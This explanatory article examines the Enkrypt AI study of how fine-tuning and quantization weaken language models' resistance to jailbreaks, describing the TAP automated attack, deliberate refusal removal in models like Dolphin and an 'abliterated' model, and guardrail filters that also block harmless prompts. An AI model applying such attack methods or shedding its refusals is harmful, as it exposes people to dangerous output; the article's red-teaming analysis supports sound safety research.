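# Fine-tuning, quantization and jailbreaks: the Enkrypt AI study of 2024 and the evidence since

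## What the study asked and how it tested models

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, which are billions of numbers. Companies such as Meta and Mistral AI publish the weights of some of their models, and anyone who downloads them can alter them. Two alterations are very common. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as a collection of database queries. Quantization means storing the weights at lower numerical precision, for example 4 bits each instead of 16, so that the model runs on a cheaper machine.

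In April 2024 Divyanshu Kumar, Anurakt Kumar, Sahil Agarwal and Prashanth Harshangi published a paper on how fine-tuning and quantization affect a model's resistance to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. All four authors worked at Enkrypt AI, a company that sells safety filters for language models. They ran an automated attack on well-known models and on fine-tuned and quantized versions of them, and counted how often it worked. Then they put a filter in front of some of the models and counted again. The revised paper, *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), concluded that fine-tuning makes models easier to jailbreak and that the filter helps a good deal. The April version had reported that quantization was clearly harmful, but the revision reported that its effect varied.

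### The copy that people run

When Meta tests a model for safety before releasing it, the results apply to the weights it tested. Someone who later downloads a fine-tuned, compressed version of that model runs different weights, and often nobody has repeated the tests on them.

Developers first train a base model, which only predicts text. It may well answer a harmful question, because on the internet answers tend to follow questions. Further training on example instructions and replies turns it into an instruct model (Meta called these "chat" models in its Llama 2 series). This stage usually includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. In one widely used method, people pick the reply they prefer from two replies to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model's weights to make the preferred reply more likely. If the prompt asks for bomb-making instructions,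 the preferred reply is a refusal.

Refusing is therefore a learned habit, stored in the same weights as everything else, and later training can overwrite it. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log P(next word of the example reply | the prompt and the reply so far)

The sum runs over every word of every reply in the new dataset. If the dataset contains only database queries, no term in the sum depends on whether the model still refuses to explain how to poison someone. Fine-tuning can therefore make the model less likely to refuse without increasing the loss. Kumar and colleagues suspected a similar effect, known as catastrophic forgetting, but did not test for it. They pointed out that safety training comes last and makes relatively few passes over its data, so it may be the easiest training to lose.

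Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, held more than 2 million public models in 2025. Hugging Face (2026) said its users were increasingly making derivatives, or altered copies, including fine-tuned models. Constellation Research, quoting a later Hugging Face report, gave a count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. The third-largest source in that report is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds, each a copy of a model made with one method at one precision.

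These counts somewhat overstate how widely the models are used. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads each, and the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the site's download records, attributes 7% of downloads, a modest share of a very large total, to models at least two modifications removed from the original. Such models also make the effects of fine-tuning harder to measure, because it takes some care to establish which model a twice-modified copy should be compared with.

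### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores a model's existing weights less precisely, without training the model on anything new. Le, in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, describes it as a widely used way to compress language models for settings with limited computing resources. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Quantizing them reduces that to 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits or 1.75 at 2 bits, plus a small overhead. For the September 2024 version of their paper, Kumar and colleagues ran all their quantization experiments on an Apple M2 Pro with 16 gigabytes of memory, which is roughly the kind of machine people quantize models for.

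The simplest rule, which the same version of the paper sets out as an equation, divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its group, multiplies the result by the largest whole number available, and rounds to the nearest whole number. With *b* bits, the whole numbers range from −(2^(b−1) − 1) to 2^(b−1) − 1, which is −127 to 127 for 8 bits, −7 to 7 for 4 bits, and only −1, 0 and 1 for 2 bits. The file stores these whole numbers and the scaling factor, which the computer uses to recover approximate weights when it runs the model.

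Take four weights: 0.42, −1.00, 0.13 and 0.07. The largest absolute value is 1.00, so the multiplier is 127, 7 or 1.

| Original weight | 8-bit copy: stored → recovered | 4-bit copy: stored → recovered | 2-bit copy: stored → recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 53 → 0.417 | 3 → 0.43 | 0 → 0 |
| −1.00 | −127 → −1.000 | −7 → −1.00 | −1 → −1.00 |
| 0.13 | 17 → 0.134 | 1 → 0.14 | 0 → 0 |
| 0.07 | 9 → 0.071 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

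The 8-bit copy is nearly exact. At 4 bits, the smallest weight is rounded to zero and the others are slightly off. At 2 bits, every weight except the largest is rounded to zero. A "quantized" model can therefore be anything from an almost perfect copy to a badly damaged one, and we can learn little about 8-bit copies from a result for 2-bit ones.

Real files lose less precision than the example. The models in the Enkrypt AI study use GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, which gives each small block of weights its own scale. An unusually large weight therefore reduces precision only within its own block. If −1.00 had fallen into a different block from the other three weights above, the largest value in their block would have been 0.42, and the 4-bit copy would have recovered 0.42, 0.12 and 0.06 without rounding the smallest to zero.

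The effect of rounding on refusals is hard to predict. Unlike fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights towards a new goal that refusing may interfere with, rounding isn't directed at any goal. It could damage a model's refusals, its ability to give useful answers to harmful requests, or both, and the balance might differ between models.

### The company and its filter

The third element of the study is the guardrail, a separate filter that screens the prompts going into a model, the replies coming out, or both. Kumar and colleagues used one that screens only prompts. The July revision describes it as a small text classifier (a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa) trained on more than 50,000 jailbreak prompts to decide whether a prompt is a jailbreak. If it decides that one is, the prompt never reaches the model. Because the filter sits outside the model, changes to the model's weights can't weaken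 it, which makes it an attractive remedy for models that have lost some of their safety training.

Enkrypt AI was also selling guardrails. Agarwal is its co-founder and chief executive, Harshangi its co-founder and chief technology officer, and Divyanshu Kumar a research engineer, according to the company's page about itself, *Building Trust in the Agent Revolution, Together*. In February 2024, two months before the paper came out, VentureBeat reported that the company had raised $2.35 million for Sentry, a gateway that passes traffic between users and models through guardrails. The article said that Sentry had cut successful jailbreaks from 6% to 0.6% for a large corporate customer running Meta's Llama2-7B. The paper's figures for Llama2-7B are almost the same, at 6% and 0.67%.

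Anaconda (2026), which distributes software for data science and AI, announced on 4 August 2026 that it had bought Enkrypt AI and that existing products would continue. In its blog post on the purchase, Anaconda also made a sales argument that nearly summarizes the 2024 paper: firms like open-weight models because they can fine-tune them, fine-tuning can bring unexpected safety problems, and Enkrypt AI's tools address those problems.

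None of this makes the results wrong, but it matters more for some of them than for others. The September version lists a public Hugging Face address for nearly every model tested, including quantized builds that one of the researchers appears to have uploaded, so outsiders can download the same files and rerun the comparison. The guardrail result, from which the company had the most to gain, is the hardest for outsiders to check. In the July revision, the researchers invited readers to contact them for details of the guardrail's training data and method.

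### Fifty requests and an automated attacker

Kumar and colleagues tested models with 50 requests that a safe model should refuse. They came from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and covered 32 categories. Patrick Chao and colleagues had picked out this subset for an earlier attack method. Most instruct models refuse such requests when asked directly, so Kumar and colleagues used a program that rewords each one repeatedly until the model complies or the program runs out of tries.

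That program is Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) described in *Tree of Attacks*. It uses one language model as an attacker and another as an evaluator to test a target model. In each round, the attacker writes several new versions of the request, and the evaluator removes any that have strayed from the original request. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator, now acting as judge, scores each answer from 1 to 10. In the original set-up, only a 10 counts as a jailbreak. If no answer scores 10, the program keeps the highest-scoring attempts and starts another round with a record of what failed. Kumar and colleagues used OpenAI models as attacker and judge, and replaced them with a newer one for the September version.

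Each model's result is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak attempt is judged to have worked. If the program succeeds on 3 of the 50 requests, the rate is 6%. Off-topic answers do not count, so a model has not been jailbroken if it is asked how to cut down a stop sign and explains how to make one.

A single successful prompt counts as a jailbreak, whether TAP finds it on the first try or after dozens of rewordings. TAP also adapts its prompts to its target, so the original model and its altered copy receive different prompts. The study therefore compares whether TAP can find any prompt that works on each model before it reaches its limit. The judge is a language model and can make mistakes, although Mehrotra and colleagues also graded answers by hand and found broadly similar results.

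The rate also depends heavily on the attack. Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP against Llama-2-Chat-7B and succeeded on 4% of the same 50 requests, close to the 6% later reported for that model in the Enkrypt AI study. Against Vicuna-13B, a chat model that other researchers had fine-tuned from a Llama model, they succeeded on 98%. They also quoted results for GCG, a rival method that uses the target's weights to search for prompts that work. GCG succeeded against Llama-2-Chat-7B on 54% of the requests, using about 256,000 queries. TAP uses only the target's replies, but anyone who has downloaded an open model has its weights and could use either method. A single-digit rate under TAP is therefore weak evidence that a model would withstand a determined attacker. A difference between two models under the same attack, judge and limit is better evidence of how altering a model affects its safety,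 provided that one model really is an altered copy of the other.

One cannot assume that other guardrails would work as well as Enkrypt AI's filter. Mehrotra and colleagues protected several models with Llama Guard, a filter from Meta that reads the prompt and the reply together. TAP still mostly worked, and its success rate against GPT-4 fell from 90% to 84%.

### Three versions of the paper

The paper has three versions, which do not all make the same claim. The first, dated 5 April 2024 and titled *Increased LLM Vulnerabilities from Fine-tuning and Quantization*, reported that both alterations "significantly" reduce resistance to jailbreaks.

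By July they had retitled it *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs: Navigating Unintended Outcomes*. They kept the claim about fine-tuning but now described quantization as having a "variable impact": negligible for one Llama model and very large for another. They left the reason to future work. But they still wrote in the introduction that quantized models are more vulnerable than the models they came from. After the results, they also wrote that the tables "conclusively" show the vulnerability of models after fine-tuning or quantization, so a reader who skips the abstract could come away with the April claim.

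The third version, dated 9 September 2024, still reported a variable effect and updated the list of models. It added Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2, each with at least one fine-tuned descendant, and quantized builds of the two Llama models.

*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (October 2024) still cites the paper by its April title, *Increased LLM Vulnerabilities from Fine-tuning and Quantization*, although the authors had already withdrawn their finding on quantization. This does little harm in an article about fine-tuning, where the authors never changed their position. But someone looking for evidence on quantization who went by the title alone would take the withdrawn finding as current.

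## What the Enkrypt AI tests found

In both versions of the paper, every fine-tuned model was easier to jailbreak than the original that Kumar and colleagues compared it with, unless the original had already complied with all 50 requests. Quantization did not consistently make models easier to jailbreak. The April version reports an attack success rate of 6% for the unaltered Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's small chat model from 2023, while the September version reports 48%.

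### Fine-tuned models

| Version | Original | Success rate | Fine-tuned versions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Llama2-7B | 6% | CodeLlama; SQLCoder | 32%; 82% |
| April | Mistral | 85.3% | Dolphin | 99% |
| April | MPT | 93% | NeuralChat | 94% |
| September | Llama-3.1 | 64% | two models | 100%; 100% |
| September | Llama-3 | 62% | four models | 100%; 100%; 100%; 68% |
| September | Llama2-chat | 48% | CodeLlama; SQLCoder | 60%; 98% |

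CodeLlama writes computer code, SQLCoder turns questions into database queries, and Dolphin and NeuralChat are general assistants. Kumar and colleagues chose which original model to pair with each fine-tuned one, and not every fine-tuned model was built from the original it was paired with.

Several comparisons had little chance of showing an effect. MPT complied with 93% of requests before fine-tuning, so its supposed descendant could score at most seven points higher. In September, the Qwen2 and Mistral originals both scored 100%, so their descendants couldn't score higher, however much safety training they lost. That leaves three Llama models and their eight descendants as the September evidence on fine-tuning. Six of the eight scored at least 36 points above their originals, and the other two scored 6 and 12 points above.

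Enkrypt AI's blog post *LLM Fine-Tuning* (August 2024) put the increase in risk from fine-tuning at 1.5 times, citing the July version of the paper for the derivation, and recommended guardrails or renewed safety training. No single multiplier describes the results well. In the paper's April results, the jailbreak risk of fine-tuned models ranged from about 1.0 times that of the original for NeuralChat to nearly 14 times for SQLCoder. The blog post also applied the figure to bias and toxicity, but the paper measured only jailbreaks.

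### Quantized copies

| Version | Model | Original | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Llama2-7B | 6% | – | – | 9% |
| April | CodeLlama | 32% | – | – | 72% |
| April | Mistral | 85.3% | – | – | 96% |
| September | Llama-3.1 | 64% | 86% | 42% | 38% |
| September | Llama-3 | 62% | 96% | 50% | 44% |
| September | Llama2-chat | 48% | 90% | 50% | 60% |

All three 8-bit copies in the April version scored higher than their originals, but only CodeLlama's rise was large. Llama2-7B's rise amounted to one or two requests out of 50. Kumar and colleagues left a quantized CodeLlama out of the September tests, so they never repeated the result with the largest rise.

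The September figures show a clear rise at 2 bits for all three models. The results at 4 and 8 bits are mixed. Kumar and colleagues wrote that these copies were more resistant to jailbreaks than the originals. That fits the results for Llama-3.1 and Llama-3 but not for Llama2-chat, whose 4-bit and 8-bit copies scored two and twelve points higher than the original.

The 8-bit results in particular are odd, because rounding to 8 bits changes the weights very little, yet Llama-3.1 fell from 64% to 38%. The set-up may partly explain this. Kumar and colleagues ran the models they loaded from Hugging Face on a cloud machine with an Nvidia processor, but ran all the quantization experiments on an Apple computer. GGUF files usually need different software from the originals, and different software can format the prompt or select the output words differently. Unless the researchers also ran the originals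 on the Apple machine, their comparison mixes the effects of rounding and the change in set-up.

### How much 50 requests can show

Each request is worth two percentage points, so a handful of lucky or unlucky outcomes can produce a respectable-looking difference. If the 50 requests are a random sample of harmful requests, and each score is a simple count out of 50, a rough 95% interval for the difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ is:

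(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/50 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/50]

For Llama-3, which scored 62%, this gives:

| Compared with Llama-3 (62%) | Difference | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Least affected fine-tuned version (68%) | +6 points | −13 to +25 |
| 4-bit copy (50%) | −12 points | −31 to +7 |
| 2-bit copy (96%) | +34 points | +19 to +49 |

Only the 2-bit result is clearly different from no change. The same formula gives a range of −45 to −7 for Llama-3.1 at 8 bits, which barely supports a real fall, and −7 to +31 for Llama2-chat at 8 bits, which is weak evidence of any change. The claim that moderate quantization makes models safer therefore depends mostly on one model. The large fine-tuning results are far bigger than chance would explain, since a rise from 62% to 100% means 19 more requests out of 50.

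These intervals are crude. Both models in a pair received the same 50 requests, so comparing them request by request would probably be more precise, but that would require the individual outcomes. The intervals also don't account for mistakes by the judge.

One experiment gives some direct evidence of how much TAP's results can vary by chance. When Mehrotra and colleagues put a filter behind GPT-3.5 that could only withhold replies, TAP's success rate on the same 50 requests rose from 76% to 84%. Such a filter is unlikely to help an attacker, so the eight-point rise is most likely noise.

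### From 6% to 48%

A rise from 3 requests to 24 is too large to be noise. Between the two versions, Kumar and colleagues changed the attacker from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o and the judge from GPT-4-turbo to GPT-4o. They didn't test either change separately, so the cause is unknown. The whole test seems to have become harsher, because other models that appear in both versions also scored higher in September: CodeLlama went from 32% to 60%, SQLCoder from 82% to 98% and Mistral from 85.3% to 100%.

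A better attacker is one plausible reason. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 combinations of attacker and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, using TAP and three similar attacks. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4o is considerably more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo, so it should find more jailbreaks in the same target.

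The choice of judge could matter just as much. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) gave four automated judges the same 596 replies, about 45% of which people had labelled harmful. Gao's figures imply that the judges would have reported success rates of roughly 3%, 8%, 36% and 53%. The three lowest figures come from small open chat models prompted to act as judges, and GPT-4o may well be a much better judge. Still, success rates from two different judges are hardly comparable unless someone has checked both judges against human labels.

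TAP is unusually vulnerable to judges wrongly giving full marks, because one reply with full marks counts as a success. Mehrotra and colleagues sent Llama-2-Chat-7B an average of 66 prompts per request. If a judge wrongly gave full marks to one harmless reply in 100, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success in 66 replies would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁶, or about 49%. The judges in the early tests must have made this error far less often, since TAP succeeded on only 4% to 6% of requests. But a small change in how readily a judge gives full marks could greatly change the final success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels, found that such errors inflated the apparent success of many attacks.

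The researchers also didn't explain how they combined three runs of the September tests into a single score. The April scores include fractions, such as 85.3% and 12.7%, that fit counts out of 150, as if the researchers had averaged three runs of 50 requests. Every September score is a multiple of 2, which would be very unlikely if the scores were averages of three runs. Perhaps the researchers reported one run, or counted a request as jailbroken if the jailbreak succeeded in any of the three.

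The choice can matter a lot. If a request has probability *p* of succeeding in one run, it has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³ of succeeding at least once in three, which turns 20% into 49%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed a more extreme effect in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly forbidden questions 50 times each, with unusually random word choice and no jailbreak, and got at least one apparently harmful answer to 83% of them. But counting any success in three runs can at most triple a rate, so it could have raised Llama-2-7b-chat from 6% to no more than 18%, and something else must account for the rest of the increase.

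An outside measurement comes close to the September figure, but it is weaker support than it looks. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that TAP succeeded on 44% of requests against Llama-2-7b-chat, 47% against Llama-3-8B and 43% against Llama-3.1-8B. It used the 160 questions that Chouldechova and colleagues later borrowed, and Llama-2-7b-chat answered 31% of them without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues pointed out that many of the questions are innocuous, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. So neither 6% nor 48% can be called the model's true rate.

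Comparisons within one version avoid most of these problems, but the size of the effect still depends on the test. SQLCoder scored 76 points above Llama2 in April and 50 points above it in September. A judge may also make different mistakes on different models' replies. If *α* is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that for a single attempt per request the expected measured rate is:

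(share of harmful replies the judge catches) × *α* + (share of harmless replies it wrongly flags) × (1 − *α*)

In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. That 14-point gap is larger than the one between Llama2-chat and CodeLlama in September. Heavily quantized or narrowly fine-tuned models may write differently from their originals, so the Enkrypt results may contain this kind of error.

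### The filter's results

Kumar and colleagues' April filter reduced the share of TAP's requests that produced a harmful answer from 82% to 12.7% on SQLCoder and from 85.3% to 31.3% on Mistral. The filter may have missed so many requests to Mistral because it was trained on jailbreak prompts. A model that seldom refuses may need only a plainly worded request, which looks less like a jailbreak.

By September, Enkrypt AI had a filter that screened replies as well as prompts. With it, the jailbreak success rate was 0% on all 26 models tested. The filter stopped about 67% of harmful queries at the prompt, so the check on replies, or the models' own refusals, must have stopped the rest. Screening replies too makes sense because a cleverly worded prompt can look harmless even when the reply does not.

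A filter that failed on 6% of requests would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 50, so zero successes in 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of about 6%. Getting the same result in 26 runs is stronger evidence that the filter stops those particular requests, but it adds much less about other requests, because the same 50 were used for every model.

A more serious gap is that Kumar and colleagues didn't report how often the filter blocked harmless prompts. A useless filter that blocked everything would also have scored 0% on all 26 models. They were also testing a product made by their own employer, Enkrypt AI. The company's *AI Research* page lists the paper beside comparisons of its guardrails with competitors' and presents its research as input to its security platform. A company selling a filter has good reason to report how rarely it blocks harmless prompts, if the figure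 is good.

### The cost of blocking

A year later, the company's researchers took up this problem in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025; the title page misspells the surname of the first author, Divyanshu Kumar). They compared commercial filters, small classifiers and general language models acting as filters. They tested each on five sets of attacks and five sets of prompts meant to show how often it interferes with legitimate use. Some of the legitimate prompts were ordinary requests, and others, such as medical or legal questions, only sounded dangerous.

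They reported F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and reach 1 only when a filter makes no mistakes. Enkrypt AI's hosted guardrail scored 0.920 and 0.864 on the two sets of dangerous-sounding but harmless prompts. If a set contains only harmless prompts and the filter lets through a share *a* of them, the F1 score is 2*a*/(1 + *a*). The guardrail's scores then mean that it wrongly blocked about 15% and 24% of the prompts. The same calculation gives between 1% and 5% for the three sets of ordinary requests. These are rough conversions, and the guardrail may have changed since 2024, but they give some idea of how often it blocks harmless prompts, which the earlier paper did not report.

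The attack results were good but well short of the earlier perfect results. The guardrail scored 1.000 on a set of long prompts that the company's own researchers had compiled, and 0.843 on WildJailbreak, a set from outside the company. Several other filters did better on WildJailbreak. Language models prompted to reason before deciding were often among the best at spotting attacks, but some took more than eight seconds per prompt, compared with about 0.05 seconds for Enkrypt AI's service.

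In Kumar and colleagues' table, Enkrypt AI's guardrail beat the Guardrails AI service on every set of attacks, on every set of legitimate prompts and on speed. That result doesn't quite support their conclusion that any gain in safety necessarily reduces usefulness or speed. The trade-off is more convincing for a single filter, because making it stricter will generally block more legitimate prompts as well as more attacks.

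A filter can block every attack and still be a considerable nuisance to users. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026), one setting of the NeMo Guardrails filter blocked every attack but also 16.22% of harmless prompts. A more permissive setting blocked no harmless prompts but missed 2.44% of attacks. These percentages could come from as few as 37 harmless prompts and 41 attacks, so the exact rates mean little. *TRACE* (2026) compared missed harm with false alarms for 18 guardrail models and found that only a few struck a reasonable balance.

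Filters also tend to do worse on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Every model was less accurate on the new prompts, and the accuracy of the best model overall fell by 57.2 percentage points. The models may have learned the style of the public collections. The 50 AdvBench requests are also public, and without details of the training data for Enkrypt AI's filter, readers can't tell how closely that data resembled the test.

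Defences did less well against TAP in independent tests than in Enkrypt AI's. Chu and colleagues found that TAP's average success rate across nine models fell from 65% to 59% with Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta that screens prompts, and to 38% with Llama Guard 3. With eight defences running together, it was still 19%. Some of the remaining successes may come from innocuous questions in their test set, which a filter should let through.

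## Fine-tuned models and the parents they are compared with

To measure how much safety training a model lost in fine-tuning, researchers have to compare it with its parent, the model its developers started from, and that parent must have had safety training. In the September version of the Enkrypt AI paper, Kumar and colleagues listed the wrong parent for at least four of the eight Llama descendants. They compared these models with Meta's instruct models, but the developers had started from Meta's base models, which had not been through safety training.

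### Where the Llama descendants came from

Developers usually name a model's parent on its model card, the page they post beside the weights. The card for THUDM's *LongWriter-llama3.1-8b*, which writes very long texts, lists the Llama-3.1 base model. The card for Nous Research's *Hermes 2 Pro*, a general assistant, lists the Llama-3 base model. Mixpeek's third-party listing, *Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B*, reproduces Hugging Face tags that also point to a base model as the parent of the newer Hermes 3.

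| Fine-tuned model | Original in the comparison | What its developers started from |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 | Llama-3.1 instruct | Llama-3.1 base |
| LongWriter | Llama-3.1 instruct | Llama-3.1 base |
| Hermes 2 Pro | Llama-3 instruct | Llama-3 base |
| Dolphin 2.9 | Llama-3 instruct | Llama-3 base |
| Hermes 2 Theta | Llama-3 instruct | Hermes 2 Pro merged with Llama-3 instruct |
| llama-3-sqlcoder-8b | Llama-3 instruct | Llama-3 instruct |
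| CodeLlama | Llama2-chat | probably Llama 2 base |
| SQLCoder-2 | Llama2-chat | a version of CodeLlama |

The five models in the table that scored 100% all descend wholly or partly from a base model. Only llama-3-sqlcoder-8b clearly started from the instruct model it was compared with, an origin its maker Defog confirms, so it provides the cleanest comparison in the study. It scored 68% against its parent's 62%, one of the smallest differences in the study. That gap is three requests and could easily be chance.

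Dolphin's developer, Eric Hartford, didn't want the model to refuse. On the model card, *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b*, he calls it uncensored and writes, "I have filtered the dataset to remove alignment and bias." A score of 100% means that the filtering worked, so it isn't evidence of accidental damage from fine-tuning. The intent behind Hermes 3 is less clear. Willison (2024), in *Nous Hermes 3*, quotes Nous Research as saying that its training data "aggressively encourages" the model to follow prompts exactly. That isn't the same as removing refusals, though a model trained this way may well refuse less.

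According to Nous Research's *Hermes 2 Theta Llama 3 8B*, the developers of Hermes 2 Theta merged the weights of Hermes 2 Pro with those of Meta's instruct model, then trained the merged model on human preferences. Meta's model had safety training, but evidently too little of its effect survived to stop TAP, the automated attack used in the study. However, merging two models is different from fine-tuning one, and Hermes 2 Pro had already scored 100%.

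The Llama 2 comparisons are harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues name CodeLlama's parent as "Llama2-7B", which is properly the base model's name, though elsewhere they use it for the chat model. They compare CodeLlama's score with the chat model's. If CodeLlama came from the base model, it had none of the chat model's safety training to lose. SQLCoder-2 is a further step from Llama 2. Its parent is CodeLlama-7B according to Kumar and colleagues, but CodeLlama-7b-Instruct according to the European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue of how open various models are. April's largest gap, between SQLCoder and Llama2, therefore covers at least two rounds of training, possibly starting from a model that seldom refused.

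The paper may also have the wrong parent for NeuralChat, which it lists as a child of MPT-7B. Intel did train an early version from MPT-7B, according to INC4AI's *Neural-Chat-v1-1*. But by December 2023 it had switched to Mistral-7B-v0.1, from which v3-3 descends through v3-1, according to Intel's *neural-chat-7b-v3-3*. If Kumar and colleagues tested v3-3, they compared two unrelated models. This would make little difference to the results, because MPT-7B complied with nearly everything anyway.

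The September results still matter to a company choosing a model, because Hermes and LongWriter are easier to jailbreak with TAP than Meta's instruct model, whatever the reason. But the reason affects what a developer should do. A developer who starts from a base model has to add safety training, while one who starts from an instruct model has to preserve the training already there. The study has only one clean example of fine-tuning an instruct model, and in that case vulnerability to jailbreaks rose only slightly.

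### An audit of public fine-tunes

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology compared a wider range of public models with their instruct versions. They also propose a repair for fine-tuned models, which gives them some incentive to find damage, though their results are hardly alarming.

Han and Takahashi began with 2,688 derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face. Keyword filtering of the model cards left about 1,300, and a language model then checked what each card documented. Only 362 clearly described the training data, and only 147 described any safety measures or intentions. From the better-documented models, they picked a varied set by hand. The sample is therefore not random, and poorly documented models could be worse.

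Their main panel has eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They measured safety with five public collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. The safety score is 100 minus the attack success rate, averaged across the five collections. A loss of ten points means attacks succeeded ten percentage points more often on average. Every model received the same fixed prompts, unlike in the TAP tests.

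| Model | Purpose | Safety points lost | Weight distance from instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | base model | 17.5 | 18.3% |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | safe conversation | 14.2 | 18.3% |
| Instruct-v2-FC | calling outside software | 5.7 | 1.3% |
| code-instruct | writing code | 3.1 | 18.3% |
| CyberXP Agent | assessing cyber threats | 2.0 | 3.8% |
| Abliterated | removing refusals | 1.9 | 3.4% |
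| APIGen-FC | calling outside software | 1.1 | 0.9% |
| Vikhr-Instruct | following instructions | −6.2 (safer) | 2.4% |

The average loss is 4.9 points, but Han and Takahashi counted the base model as one of the fine-tunes, even though the instruct model was derived from it. Without the base model, the average loss is 3.1 points.

The last column exposes two more mismatched parents. For one large block of weights *W* in the middle of each model, Han and Takahashi calculated:

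distance = 100 × ‖*W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(instruct)‖ / ‖*W*(instruct)‖

Here ‖*W*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Light fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so a model lightly fine-tuned from the base model stays about as far from the instruct model as the base model is. Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct are both 18.3% away from the instruct model, the same distance as the base model. The descriptions in ahczhg's *Llama-3.2-1B-Aegis-SFT-DPO* and Featherless' *llama-3.2-1b-code-instruct* (2025) also give the base model as the parent.

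Whether Aegis-SFT-DPO and the code model lost or gained points depends on which parent they are compared with. Compared with the instruct model, Aegis-SFT-DPO lost 14.2 points and the code model lost 3.1. Compared with the base model, Aegis-SFT-DPO gained 3.3 points and the code model gained 14.4. Without the three models at 18.3%, the other five lost an average of only 0.9 points, and one of those five was meant to lose its refusals.

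That model's name, Abliterated, may be misleading. Its developer edited the weights to remove refusals, yet it lost only 1.9 points. Han and Takahashi also measured how strongly each model's internal activity separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and found the same separation in Abliterated as in the instruct model. The edit may not have worked, or the test may miss much of the damage.

The test results may be misleading because Han and Takahashi told each model, before every prompt, to refuse unsafe requests. A model that had partly lost its tendency to refuse might still follow that instruction, and a user who left it out could see worse behaviour. The instruction may also explain how training on code could make a base model look safer, since a model that learns to follow instructions can follow an instruction to refuse.

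The scoring could also err in the other direction, making a model that has lost its ability to write appear unsafe. On HarmBench, one of the five collections, the judges were told to count a reply as harmful if it didn't clearly refuse. In a published example, a damaged 27-billion-weight Qwen model replied with a string of punctuation marks, and the judges counted this as a successful attack.

The three judges, all language models, were unanimous on only 22.4% of replies from repaired models across the study's 15 benchmarks, less than the 25% expected from three coin flips. The majority label is more reliable than this suggests, at least on HarmBench, where a separate AI judge agreed with it on 79.2% of a sample of replies. Still, an average loss of 0.9 points, or even 4.9, is small compared with the disagreement among the judges.

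By contrast, fine-tuning did not consistently make four relatives of Qwen3-1.7B less safe. On average they were 0.7 points safer than the original, but a code model lost 13.5 points and a tool-using model gained 18.5. All four, including the tool-using model, also became far more likely to refuse harmless requests, by an average of 20.1 points, which made them less useful.

### A much larger effect in Cisco's test

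Cisco, which sells a product for testing AI models, found that three versions of Llama-2-7B adapted for medicine, finance and law gave harmful replies much more often than the original. Its researchers gave each model the same 250 jailbreak prompts and scored the replies from 0 to 4 for understanding, compliance and harmfulness. Between 26.4% and 27.6% of the adapted models' replies scored above 1 for harmfulness, compared with 1.6% of the original's.

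The adapted models understood the prompts slightly less well than the original, so better understanding can't explain the rise. A difference of about 25 points on 250 prompts is also far too large to be chance. Cisco's summary describes the adapted models as "over 22 times more likely" to produce a harmful response, but that figure is a ratio of odds. If a harmful response has probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). Going from 1.6% to 26.4% multiplies the odds by about 22 and the probability by 16.5.

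It is also unclear which model Cisco's adapted models were trained from. Cisco calls the original Llama-2-7B, but that model gave harmful answers to so few jailbreaks that it was almost certainly the chat version. Cisco describes the adapted models as chat models, but quotes their developers as saying they continued training "LLaMA-7B", the name of an older base model. Cisco's test is strong evidence that specialised training can remove refusals if the adapted models came from the chat model. If they came from a base model, the gap between them and the original mostly reflects safety training that only the original received.

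Cisco's results differ from Han and Takahashi's but don't necessarily contradict them. Cisco used only jailbreaks, and the adapted models it tested had been trained extensively on specialist texts, such as medical abstracts, while several models in the Japanese panel barely differed from their parent.

### Training on harmless data

Researchers can be sure of a fine-tuned model's parent if they do the training themselves. They test an instruct model, train it on a chosen dataset and repeat the test. Nothing else changes, so any rise in harmful replies must come from the training or from chance.

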